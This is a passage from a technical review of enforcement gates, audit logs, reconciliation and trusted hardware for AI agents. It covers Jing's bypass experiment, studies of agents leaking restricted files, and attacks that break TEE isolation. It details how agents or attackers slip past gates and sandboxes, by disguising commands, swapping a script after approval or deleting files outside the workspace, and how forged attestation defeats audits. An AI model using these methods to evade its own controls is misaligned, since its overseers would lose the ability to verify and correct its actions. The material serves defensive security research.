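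Violations are therefore easier to prove than compliance. One authenticated 5,000-euro refund and a complete record of the agent's permissions are enough to prove a violation. To support the claim that no violation occurred, the auditor needs independent records that would have shown one. *Auditable Claims* adds that these are only minimum requirements, and that the system may also need a gateway that no action can bypass. It also criticizes the EU's AI Act because Article 12 requires logging for high-risk systems without specifying which records, or whose records, would settle such a claim.

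*Auditable Claims* also cites a preprint that tested this directly. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of an agent harness. The harness's own hash-chained log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. The sample is small, and the proof largely predicts the failure of the harness's own log. The outside log's success depends on its having recorded every affected action, so the result wouldn't carry over to actions that no other system records.

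Some agent designs can detect some tampering, such as deleted entries. *HANSARD* (2026), an architecture for investigating incidents among groups of agents, places recorders at five points: language model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task delegation. Each recorder keeps its signing key in a trusted execution environment and numbers the entries for each channel consecutively. If someone later removes entry 1,017, the gap between 1,016 and 1,018 reveals the deletion.

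The guarantee applies only to channels that pass through a recorder, as *HANSARD* acknowledges. It also requires an honest recorder, because a compromised one could let an action through without numbering it and give 1,017 to the next action, leaving no gap. Gaps in the numbering would reveal records deleted by an agent or storage operator, but not actions left out by an attacker who controls what the recorder numbers.

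Signed receipts have a similar limit. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), a separate layer signs a receipt for each action that was actually executed, and other programs later check the receipts for discrepancies. An agent that lies about its work can't forge a receipt without the signing key, but an attacker who controls the signing layer can sign false ones. *AUDITA* has the same limit. Its assumptions state that an insider's message with a valid key passes and that the system attributes it to that insider.

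*AuthGuard-R* likewise assumes that its gate creates records correctly, and states that its game doesn't guarantee that every event was logged. Tallam makes a stronger claim for Five-Plane, calling its evidence records "complete by construction" because every decision generates one, and adds that links between the records show an auditor which ones are missing. Those links can reveal a record that was created and then lost, but not a payment that a compromised component made without requesting a decision, because no other record would refer to the payment.

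### Comparing the log with the payment system

Suppose the payment system reports 1,012 completed refunds for a day, while the gateway's log has 1,000. Reconciling the two shows that at least 12 refunds are missing from the log, even if its hashes, tags and witness signatures are all valid.

The number of missing payments could be higher. If the attacker added five entries for refunds that never happened, only 995 entries match real refunds, and 17 payments are missing from the log. If an attacker hid 12 refunds and invented 12 others, both totals would be 1,012, and comparing them would not reveal the tampering.

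The two systems therefore need shared identifiers. The payment system could assign each refund a transaction number, which the gateway copies into its entry. The verifier then looks for numbers that appear in only one system's records, and compares the amount and receiving account for numbers that appear in both. An order number alone might not be enough, because a customer who returns two items from one order may receive two refunds. The verifier also has to reject duplicate transaction numbers, or the attacker could use one genuine number to support several entries.

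The payment system must number refunds itself, because the attacker could reuse or skip numbers that the gateway supplied. Consecutive numbering also lets the verifier check whether its list is complete. If the list runs from 1 to 1,012 but lacks 640, someone must explain the gap.

Unmatched refunds don't always mean an attack. A refund that the payment system completes just before midnight may appear in the next day's log, so the shop could carry such cases over for a day before raising an alarm. A gateway that hasn't been compromised may also lose records, for example when two processes write to the log at once. And if support staff can pay urgent refunds directly, all 12 missing entries might be for those refunds, so the verifier needs a record of them too. If nobody investigates because the list always contains a few harmless cases, an attacker's refunds can go unnoticed.

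Racioppi sets a strict standard for Mandato's planned comparison of tool-server records with the proxy's log, counting any call without a log entry as a defect. The shop would benefit from adopting that standard, because malicious gaps are easier to find when there are fewer harmless ones.

Reconciliation fails if an attacker controls both sources, or if one administrator account can edit both. It also can't check actions that leave only one record. If an agent reads a customer list and the database doesn't log reads, the verifier has nothing to compare with the gateway's log. Refunds are easier to check because the bank keeps its own record of them.

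For services that don't offer auditors such a list, *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. An attacker who controls only the agent's side can't forge that receipt, so it is better evidence than one the gateway signs about itself. But the guarantee covers each receipt separately, not the whole set, and the design doesn't solve suppression or collusion. If the payment system's receipts reached the verifier through the gateway, the attacker could drop 12 of the 1,012. Numbering the receipts consecutively would expose a gap in the middle, but not the loss of the last 12. To reveal that loss, the payment system would have to send its current count directly to the verifier at regular intervals.

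## A controlled experiment on separated roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against an agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer, and how much refused work and lost time the defences caused. Proofs about logs don't provide these measurements, because they only establish what an attacker could do to a record. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher.

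### The four roles

In Jing's design, a planner drafts an action, a policy gate judges it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is a decision point, the executor an enforcement point and the auditor an audit verifier. The policy is a file of 17 rules, and there is no separate role for writing it. Jing stored hashes of the policy and the gate's code in a place the agent couldn't write to, so that later changes to either would be visible.

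The agent can submit an action either as a command, which is a line of text for the operating system, or as a structured request, which names one operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths. Commands are harder to judge because the same command can be written in many ways, and a gate that searches for forbidden text may miss some of them.

The gate returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". "Ask" means that a person has to approve the action, and silence counts as refusal. An approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once, like the shop's single-use refund authorisation. The executor recalculates the hash of those bytes before running them.

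Jing's attacker is the agent itself, or someone who has taken it over with malicious instructions. The attacker can submit anything, change a file after the gate has approved it, and forge or reuse approvals. Jing assumes the attacker can't alter the gate, the policy file or the log.

### The test cases

Jing wrote 313 cases, fixed them before testing any version of the system, and did not adjust them afterwards:

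- 54 ordinary tasks that the agent should be able to do
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 bypass attempts, which disguise a forbidden action so that the gate won't recognise it
- 31 attempts to change an action after approval or to misuse an approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file or a log that the system can't write to

Five of the bypass attempts could not have run on any system, because Windows doesn't recognise the disguised commands. Jing left them out of the main results, so they don't count as attempts the gate stopped. The main results cover the remaining 117 attempts.

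The main results also count every "ask" as if the action had gone ahead. This is the right assumption for an agent that runs unattended and can approve its own requests. Fewer attacks would succeed if an attentive person answered the requests.

### What stopped the attacks

Jing tested eight versions of the system, each with a different set of protections. These five form the main comparison:

| Version | Successful bypass attempts, out of 117 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
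|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no checks | 115 | 98.3% | 94.0–99.5% |
| Text-matching gate | 51 | 43.6% | 35.0–52.6% |
| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% |
| All four roles, plus a check of the exact bytes before execution | 36 | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% | 4.1–14.0% |

Any attack that one of these versions stopped also failed against the later ones. The intervals account for the small number of cases, but they don't indicate how a real attacker would fare, because Jing chose the cases by hand. An attacker who found one of the nine successful disguises would use it every time.

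A version that accepted only structured requests let through 22.2% of the bypass cases it could be tested on. There were only 18 of these, and the interval runs from 9.0% to 45.2%, so this version may be no better than the full system without the sandbox.

The version with all four roles stopped 15 more attacks than the text-matching gate, but it is hard to say why, because Jing changed several things at once, including the kinds of request the system accepted, how it handled faults and what it recorded. The auditor reviews the log afterwards, so it can't have stopped any of the 15. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the benefit of separating the roles by itself.

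Two of the comparisons are cleaner because only one thing changed in each. The first added a sandbox, an operating system restriction on where a program may write, which stopped 27 of the 36 remaining bypass attempts. A sandbox acts on the file that a command reaches, so the wording of the command matters much less. Jing concedes that reporting only the final 7.7% would credit the architecture for attempts that the operating system blocked.

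The experiment also isolates the effect of checking the exact bytes. Without this check, an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and have the executor run the new version. Adding the check raised the share of blocked post-approval attacks from 61.3% to 90.3% (from 19 to 28 of 31), while adding the sandbox did not change it. The check made no difference to the bypass attempts, which don't involve changing anything after approval.

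Openly dangerous operations remained a weakness. Jing reports that the text-matching gate wrongly allowed 31.1% of them, the four roles 29.7% and the sandboxed version 23.0% (17 of 74 cases). These figures may include operations that the gate referred to a person, since the counting rule treats those as executed.

### A predicted figure and a real one

Jing predicted the 7.7% using a behavioural model, a program that estimates what the sandbox would block. Jing then ran 94 of the bypass attempts against the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and 5 of the 66 (7.6%) had an effect.

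The two totals are almost the same, but this seems to be largely a coincidence. The model predicted that five of the 94 attempts would succeed, but five different ones did. It is therefore a poor guide to which attacks the sandbox stops. For the 66 usable cases alone, its predicted success rate was 3.0%.

The five successes in the real run were not equally serious. In three, the agent deleted files inside its own workspace, and a fourth was unreliable because of files left over from the agent's work. In the only clear escape, the agent deleted a decoy file outside the workspace without any error message. The sandbox blocked writing anywhere outside the workspace, but it blocked deletion only on the same disk volume. Jing's model included the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing a file also blocks deleting it.

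Running the same attempts with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence for it. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, the attempt failed with the sandbox on and ran with it off. No pair showed the reverse. The attempts were actually executed, so the result doesn't depend on the behavioural model.

During the first attempt at the unprotected half of this test, two of the attack commands reached the live installation over a network path and deleted a protected file. Jing detected the deletion through a canary, an automatic check for unwanted changes that ran with every case. Jing then restored an identical copy of the file and excluded six risky commands before repeating the run.

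### Instructions in place of a gate

An organisation could skip the gate and instead tell the model to ask before doing anything dangerous. Jing tested this with three 2026 models from different developers. Each model received the same instructions and judged 150 of the cases five times, and Jing used the majority answer for each case.

| System | Successful bypass attempts | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
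|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, instructions only | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, instructions only | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra, instructions only | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Jing's system with the sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

Jing calls this comparison directional, meaning it shows which approach does better but not by how much. The models judged a sample of the cases, while the full system ran on all of them. The models also had five attempts at each case, and some of their answers were unreadable, whereas the gate judged each case once and always returned a clear verdict.

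The counting rule also makes the models look worse than they might be in practice, because it counts asking for approval as going ahead, even though the models were instructed to ask. GPT-6 Astra never refused anything, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls, and a person might then have stopped some of the attacks. The same rule gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a perfect score on ordinary tasks, even though it asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its calls on them. Somebody would have to answer all those requests, and people who get many of them tend to stop reading them.

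The models were also inconsistent. Although Jing set them to their least random setting, five repetitions of a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker could therefore resubmit a refused request and hope for a different answer. Resubmitting a request doesn't help against a deterministic gate, which is also cheaper because it uses no language model. The models' decisions cost an average of $0.22 each, which would be $220 a day for the shop's 1,000 refunds.

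### Refused tasks and slow look-ups

With the sandbox, Jing's system refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The behavioural model's figure was 11 (20.4%), but Jing reviewed each refusal and found that the model had misclassified five read-only tasks as attempts to write. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 5.2% and 22.2%.

The gate didn't refuse any of these tasks. It let the agent write to its workspace and to a folder for temporary files, but the sandbox permitted writing only in the current working directory, so the operating system blocked some tasks that the gate had approved. Two components that enforce the same policy need to permit the same actions, and when different teams run them, somebody has to keep their rules consistent.

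Stricter rules can reduce an agent's performance much more. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to one effect in the outside world, even if a connection fails and the agent has to try again. In the system's strictest setting, the agent can take only actions that exactly match a list the user approved in advance. This setting reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points.

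Jing's system also became slower as its log grew. Before running an action, the executor must find the approval in the log and check that nobody has used it. On an empty log, a decision took 4 to 6 milliseconds. At 50,000 lines, finding a new approval took about 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest entry took about 676 milliseconds, because the program read the whole file each time. The shop could reach 50,000 lines in less than two weeks if each of its 1,000 daily refunds produced one entry each for the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing of the case.

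Jing then made the program read the log backwards from the end. In a log of the same size, finding a new approval now took 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest entry still took 228. An attacker could slow the system down by repeatedly presenting very old approvals. An index would probably solve this, but it would need the same protection as the log.

Some of the measured slowdown came from the test itself. In a 24-hour run, each additional 10,000 lines added 50 milliseconds. Jing's fix reduced this to about 25 milliseconds. Jing then found that the test program was also reading the entire log, and correcting that reduced the figure to 4.6 milliseconds. The last run lasted only six hours, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable.

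### Lost records and hidden defects

When the system handled one action at a time, the log was complete. When several processes wrote to it at once, records disappeared without any warning:

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Twelve lines were also damaged, and the program that read the log skipped them without reporting them. Jing fixed the losses by making the processes take turns and forcing each entry onto the disk before the next one. In five repetitions with up to eight writers, no records went missing, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

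If the shop lost 9.66% of its records, reconciliation would turn up about 97 unexplained payments a day, enough to hide a dozen stolen refunds. The shop would rarely lose that many, because two processes would seldom write at the same time. A company with thousands of agents would be at greater risk. *CATP* includes agents racing to write audit entries among the threats it addresses.

Making the log tamper-evident would not have prevented these losses, so an organisation should also test its log under heavy load before relying on it as evidence.

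The lost records were one of four defects that Jing found by running tests. In an early version, approvals covered only the description of an action, so the agent could replace the file afterwards. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file, and none ran after the fix. A later version blocked only 77.8% of the agent's attempts to reuse approvals until Jing made each approval single-use.

The remaining defect was a programming mistake that caused two kinds of structured request to fail every time. The gate treated each failure as a denial, which looked like strictness in the overall figures and made the system seem safer than it was. Failing closed can hide a fault this way because the gate blocks attacks along with legitimate requests.

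Jing stresses that design review found none of the four. Because the work had a single author, this may reflect how little independent review there was as much as how well tests work. Tests can also miss problems, especially when the developer chooses the cases. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) describes a gate that performed consistently in its first set of tests. Independent inspectors then tried further inputs and found 15 conflicts between its decisions and the reference answers. After the developers fixed the earlier problems, another inspection found new violations.

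### Rules that depend on facts the model can't see

Jing's gate checks what an action does to files and commands. Many organisational rules depend on other facts, such as who the recipient is. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested what happens when an agent doesn't have those facts. In one case, a user asks the agent to send a new engineer everything in an onboarding folder. One file with a harmless name contains guidance on pay that only human resources and managers may see. Nothing in the folder indicates this restriction, so the agent sends the file.

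Wu and Gong wrote 120 cases about office email and file sharing. In 60 of them, carrying out the request would break a rule, and the other 60 were safe cases for comparison. No case involved an attacker or a user who meant harm. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked through all the cases, and people reviewed all 600 records of what the agents did.

The models broke the rule in 286 of the 300 risky runs (95.3%), with rates for individual models ranging from 90.0% to 98.3%. Their instructions were to be fast and not to ask unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong acknowledge probably increased the number of violations.

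Adding the organisation's general rules to the instructions helped, but the models still broke them in 122 of 300 runs (40.7%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 25% of its risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. A general rule can restrict some files to human resources without giving the model a way to identify those files.

Wu and Gong then compared two outside checks on the original runs. One searched outgoing content for telltale signs such as sums of money or words about pay. It judged 68.8% of the runs correctly and caught only about 40% of the violations. Wu and Gong kept this filter simple on purpose, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products.

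The other check, Sentinel, has access to a map of the organisation's people, documents and projects. It adds the proposed action to a temporary copy of the map and tests whether the result breaks any of seven rules. It classified 93.0% of the runs correctly, with 5 false alarms and 37 missed violations. In ten of the missed violations it had asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong did not count as stopping the action.

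Sentinel had an advantage that a real company's software would lack, because its map contained every relevant fact about the invented organisation. Wu and Gong therefore removed people and documents from the map at random and measured how many violations Sentinel still caught:

| Share of the map remaining | Average share of violations caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
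| 50% | 51.6% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

The top figure is higher than in the main test because this simulation used the violations as Wu and Gong had designed them, rather than everything the models did. Some violations were still detectable with an empty map because they depended only on where the conversation had started.

These results give a reason to separate enforcement from the agent even when there is no attack. The decision point can hold personnel records or document restrictions that the organisation wouldn't want to show to a language model. But this information then needs protection too. An attacker who could mark a former lawyer as current in the staff directory might get confidential files sent to that person, even though the policy, the gate and the log all worked correctly. So the directory should not share a trust boundary with the agent either.

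The study covers one kind of office work, and the same two authors designed both the cases and Sentinel. Its evidence is stronger for the claim that enforcement needs information the model doesn't have than for any particular detection rate.

### Experiments with a compromised gate

Neither experiment gives the attacker control of the enforcement software. As of November 2026, no published experiment appears to have given an attacker full control of an AI agent's policy gate and then measured which actions got through and which of those the audit detected. The tests by Nazir and colleagues come close because some of their decision nodes issued false permits. However, those nodes handled health data, and the honest majority outvoted them.

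More often, researchers compromise the agent and trust everything else. Tong and colleagues gave an attacker complete control of the component that proposes actions, and their system blocked all 44 attacks while admitting all 44 matching legitimate requests. They exclude compromised enforcement components, and state that compromising the gateway would defeat the property that depends on it. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, likewise test a hostile agent against a trusted gateway and executor. They argue, but do not test, which guarantees would be lost if an attacker took over each trusted part. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) studies changes made after approval, as Jing does, and also trusts the gateway's host.

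Other experiments come closer to testing a compromised decision point. In one case in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), the attacker has a trusted participant's real signing key, but that participant passes authorisations along and doesn't decide on them. *KedgeFlow* (2026) includes a test with a deliberately permissive policy. The unwanted action received a valid authorisation and went ahead, as it would if the decision point were compromised.

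*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in analysing the problem. It puts the agent and its supervising software in separate trusted execution environments, and sends the log to an outside ledger that accepts only new entries. The ledger serves the same purpose as the shop's checkpoints. An attacker who took over the supervising side would put at risk only the entries from the last few seconds before the takeover. Even then, records of new encrypted web connections can't go missing, because the system opens each connection only after the ledger has confirmed its record.

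Abdollahi and colleagues tested the speed of this arrangement but not its resistance to attack. Waiting for the ledger added 259 milliseconds to each connection and about 4% to the time an agent took to complete a task. They ran the tests on a development board that imitates the protected hardware because no suitable processor was on sale.

There is also no measurement of whether moving the gate away from the agent helps. Kodathala acknowledges that aiAuthZ has not been compared with an identical policy running on the agent's own machine, a comparison that would show how much the boundary itself contributes. Jing's experiment has the same gap because all the roles ran on one computer and so shared its administrator. Its tests covered only the boundary between the agent and the other roles.

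Jing's closest test of a failed gate was a group of 32 faults, and the system failed closed in 28 of them (87.5%). This result shows how the system handles a missing file or a broken log, but not how it handles an attacker who can switch the safeguard off.

Jing's results also cast some doubt on the assumption that the agent can't touch the gate. The sandbox didn't reliably prevent deletion outside the workspace, and a live run would have destroyed the gate, so Jing ran the real attacks against a copy of the system in a different location. In the live layout, an attacker might have been able to delete the gate instead of getting past its checks.

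## Laboratory attacks on the isolation of enforcement components

Jing's four roles all ran on one computer, under the same administrator. Trusted execution environments, which Sharma's EHV uses to protect enforcement, are meant to keep even an administrator out, but since 2025 researchers have defeated all three kinds that Intel and AMD sell for servers.

### What the hardware promises

Suppose the shop runs its gateway on a server rented from a cloud provider. The provider controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into virtual machines for different customers. Normally, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read and change everything in the shop's virtual machine, including the payment credential. Intel's SGX shields a single program from the hypervisor, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine. All three block access by other software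 and encrypt the protected memory. Wilke explains in a dissertation on their weaknesses that this encryption should also stop physical attacks.

Attestation lets the shop check remotely which software the provider has started. As the virtual machine starts, the system computes a hash of the loaded software, called a measurement, and signs it on request with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The shop could then keep the payment credential and the record-signing key in a separate key service that releases them only to a machine whose measurement matches the approved gateway's.

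Neither protection covers an attacker who takes over the genuine gateway through a flaw in its code. The manufacturers also exclude attackers who can tamper with the hardware, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes. A server's operator can usually open the case. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications nevertheless use these products to avoid trusting the operator.

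### StackWarp

SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the hypervisor but can't read the protected memory. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) found that such an attacker could still disrupt how the processor keeps track of its place in a program. The attack requires hyperthreading, a common setting that lets two streams of work share one processor core.

| What the researchers obtained | Successful attempts |
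|---|---|
| A private RSA key used for signing | 49 of 100 |
| A login without the password | 7 of 10 |
| Administrator rights inside the virtual machine | 16 of 20 |
| Their own code running in the operating system's core | 10 of 10 |

No attempt crashed the virtual machine, so an attacker could keep trying. Each attempt on the RSA key took less than a tenth of a second. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.51⁵, or about 97%. An attacker could use this method to steal the key of a gateway that signed its records with RSA, although Zhang and colleagues tested only one cryptographic library.

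The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers ran that test on a Ryzen processor that their list marks as unsuitable for the complete attack because it lacks AMD's virtual machine protection.

All eight AMD processors the researchers examined, from the first Zen generation to Zen 5, had the underlying fault. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 server series as affected and the older 7001 and 7002 as unaffected, but the researchers mark a 7002 processor as vulnerable. The two accounts probably differ because the older series offer only earlier versions of the protection, which the researchers already consider broken. The researchers found no equivalent fault on the one Intel processor they tried with TDX.

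Zhang and colleagues reported the fault to AMD on 24 March 2025, and AMD released the first processor updates on 14 July. The findings stayed secret until 15 January 2026, which gave operators about six months to install the updates. Turning off hyperthreading also stops the attack on servers without the updates.

AMD rated the flaw 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on a newer one. AMD calculated both scores assuming no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery of a private key. The scores are also low partly because the attacker needs administrator rights on the server, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect against attackers who have those rights.

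Attestation can help with the patching problem. For most affected series, AMD has published the minimum update level that an attestation report should show. The shop's key service could check each server's report against this minimum and withhold the gateway's keys from an unpatched server.

### Forged attestation through software

That check is useful only if the report is genuine. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that forges the report. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack succeeded every time and required no physical access. The attacker must control the server's startup firmware as well as the hypervisor, but AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted. AMD's security processor then reports that it has set up the memory protections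 when it hasn't.

AMD issued firmware updates, and researchers at the same university found another way to achieve the same result. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that can read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, made public the same week in November, lets privileged software read data from protected virtual machines but does not forge reports. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* section dates AMD's first fixes for both to 12 August 2026. AMD planned to send server makers more firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December.

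A cloud administrator who can forge an attestation report can start a modified gateway that ignores the shop's 200-euro cap. The administrator can then present the approved measurement to the key service and receive the real payment credential, without breaking into the original gateway.

### Attacks with a circuit board

Other researchers attacked hardware that the manufacturers' security guarantees did not cover, by placing an interposer (a small circuit board) between the processor and a memory module. Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

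| Attack | Equipment | Memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under 50 euros | DDR4 | Read and write access to SGX memory, the key behind SGX attestation, and forged SEV-SNP reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |
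| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Forged TDX reports, and the memory of a TDX virtual machine in its default mode |

KU Leuven, where some of Battering RAM's developers work, reported the attack's price. One of those developers, De Meulemeester (2026), also reports that the attack could plant lasting backdoors in virtual machines protected by AMD's hardware.

Before these attacks, published estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. They extracted keys from Intel machines that were up to date and had Intel's highest trust rating. With such a key, they could sign a report for software running without any protection.

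They also showed that a computer could pass off an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another machine as its own. This matters for EHV's masking because an attestation from a protected GPU would not by itself prove that the agent's model was running on that GPU.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) changed the stored measurement of their own virtual machine to that of a trusted one. Intel's genuine system then issued a valid report for it, so they did not have to steal an attestation key. The attack needs only one brief visit to install an interposer, and the attacker does the rest through software. An optional, stronger memory mode would have protected other customers' virtual machines, but it did not prevent this forgery.

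These attacks are cheap partly because the manufacturers chose a simpler form of encryption for servers. In TEE.fail, the same data at the same memory address always encrypted to the same value, so an observer could recognise repetitions. DDRop exploits the processor's inability to check whether encrypted data is the latest version. According to Chuang and colleagues, an earlier form of SGX for personal computers had stronger protection, but Intel dropped it to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

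Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside what its memory encryption covers, and it declined to list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies also consider DDRop out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the encryption in existing processors.

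Physical attacks remain a risk to a shop even if its cloud provider guards its buildings. An attacker who needs only an attestation key can buy a suitable Intel server, extract its key at home, and sign reports that appear to come from an approved gateway. The shop can prevent this by accepting reports only from a list of processors in known data centres, so that an attacker has to reach one of those servers. Intel says that platform owners can identify their machines through the certificates used in attestation, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists.

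### Which parts fall together

If the gateway and decision point share a protected area, an attacker who breaks that area's isolation can control decisions and sign records, and the area's attestation may still look correct. The shop therefore still needs reconciliation.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can pass off unapproved software as the approved enforcement point. Rebuilding the real gateway doesn't stop the attack, because the unapproved software runs on another machine. The shop has to stop accepting the stolen key and replace every secret that the key service gave to that software.

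Neither kind of attack reaches the policy-signing key on the finance department's own device, or the records the audit verifier has already received. But if the department stored that key in the same key service and let any machine with a valid report retrieve it, an attacker with a forged report could retrieve it too.

Running the verifier in protected hardware on the same provider's servers creates a shared cause of failure, the c in the earlier formula, because one malicious administrator could attack both virtual machines with the same method. Using AMD hardware for one and Intel for the other would have helped against StackWarp, but it helps less against a technician with an interposer, since TEE.fail affects both manufacturers. Running the verifier with a different provider, or in the shop's own office, also avoids the shared administrator.

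### From success rates to likelihood

An attacker outside the protected area has to gain control of the hypervisor or reach the hardware, and then has to defeat the isolation. The probability of a breach by this route is

chance of access × chance that isolation fails, given access

Laboratory experiments measure only the second factor, the chance that an attack succeeds once the attacker controls the hypervisor. If an attacker gained control of the shop's hypervisor in 1% of years (an invented figure), StackWarp's 97% success rate after five attempts on an unpatched server would expose the gateway's RSA key in about 0.97% of years. The protected hardware would have barely reduced the risk. On a patched server, the second factor depends on flaws that nobody has published or fixed, which these experiments can't measure.

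There is little evidence about the use of these attacks outside the laboratory. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-29943* (2026) lists no known exploitation of StackWarp, but that entry dates from 16 January 2026, the day after publication. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes TEE.fail's demonstrations against two blockchain services, one on a non-production system and the other on a test network. A victim might not notice a real attack. After reading a virtual machine's memory with DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues restored the original data, and the machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged.

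Researchers published at least five attacks on SEV-SNP between January and November 2026: StackWarp, Fabricked, DDRop, Mior and Skyfall. The count partly reflects how much attention the technology receives, so it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed. It is still a good reason for the shop to expect another flaw during the life of its gateway and to plan for a period without a patch.

### Splitting the protected component

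Dividing the protected software can limit how many keys a single breach exposes. All the validating computers in Secret, a blockchain network, held the same master key in protected hardware, so Chuang and colleagues could obtain it by extracting just one computer's private key. If the shop's gateways in several countries shared one record-signing key, a breach in France would let the attacker forge German records too.

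The shop could also split a single gateway into three components, one to read incoming requests, one to decide on them, and one to number and sign the records. A flaw in the code that reads requests would then no longer expose the signing key directly. An attacker who controlled the deciding component could still submit false records for signature, but couldn't steal the key and keep signing false records after the shop rebuilt that component.

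Small components could also make stronger encryption practical. A program that compares refunds with a cap, for example, would fit easily within the old 512-megabyte limit. This could help only on future hardware, because TEE.fail affects nearly all the protected server hardware now on the market.

Splitting enforcement into components achieves little against a malicious hypervisor if they all run on the same server, since the attacker can break into them one after another. To get a real trust boundary, the shop has to run them on separate servers with separate administrators, which costs more and adds points of failure. If every refund needs three components that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, refunds are available only about 99.7% of the time. They are then unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single component.

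The connections between the components also need protection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes tests of seven ways to tie an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from showing a client a genuine server's report while diverting the client's data to a compromised server. Every additional protected component needs at least one more such connection, so the shop would probably do best to start by moving only the signing key to a separate machine.

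## Incidents and the records that revealed them

The victim of a real attack, unlike a researcher running one in a laboratory, has to work out whether it succeeded by using whatever records survive. Two well-documented breaches, at the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011 and at the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, show how much the victim's ability to do this depends on where the records were kept.

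### DigiNotar's logs

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of a breach of the company's network. An intruder entered the network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment with the issuing servers on 1 July and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. The intruder took control of all eight issuing servers.

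DigiNotar had separated some duties. Two people had to approve a request before an employee in another room submitted it for signing. The issuing servers were behind a hand scanner and a PIN lock, and the private keys were in separate hardware that staff activated with smartcards. But once a key was active, the issuing software could sign requests automatically. An intruder who controlled that software could bypass the two approvers, because no later step checked for their approval.

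The software also kept its logs on the same eight servers. The investigators found that someone had tampered with the logs and deleted or changed database records. They therefore treated a suspicious entry as only weak evidence that something had happened, and did not take the absence of suspicious entries as evidence that nothing had happened.

Investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates but could not establish how many more there were. Several servers, including the one for government certificates and legally binding signatures, held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. The software may also have been able to issue a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different key. DigiNotar therefore could not revoke only the certificates it knew to be false and keep the rest. A complete list of issued certificates on a system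 the intruder couldn't reach might have allowed that, although customers might have abandoned the company anyway. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

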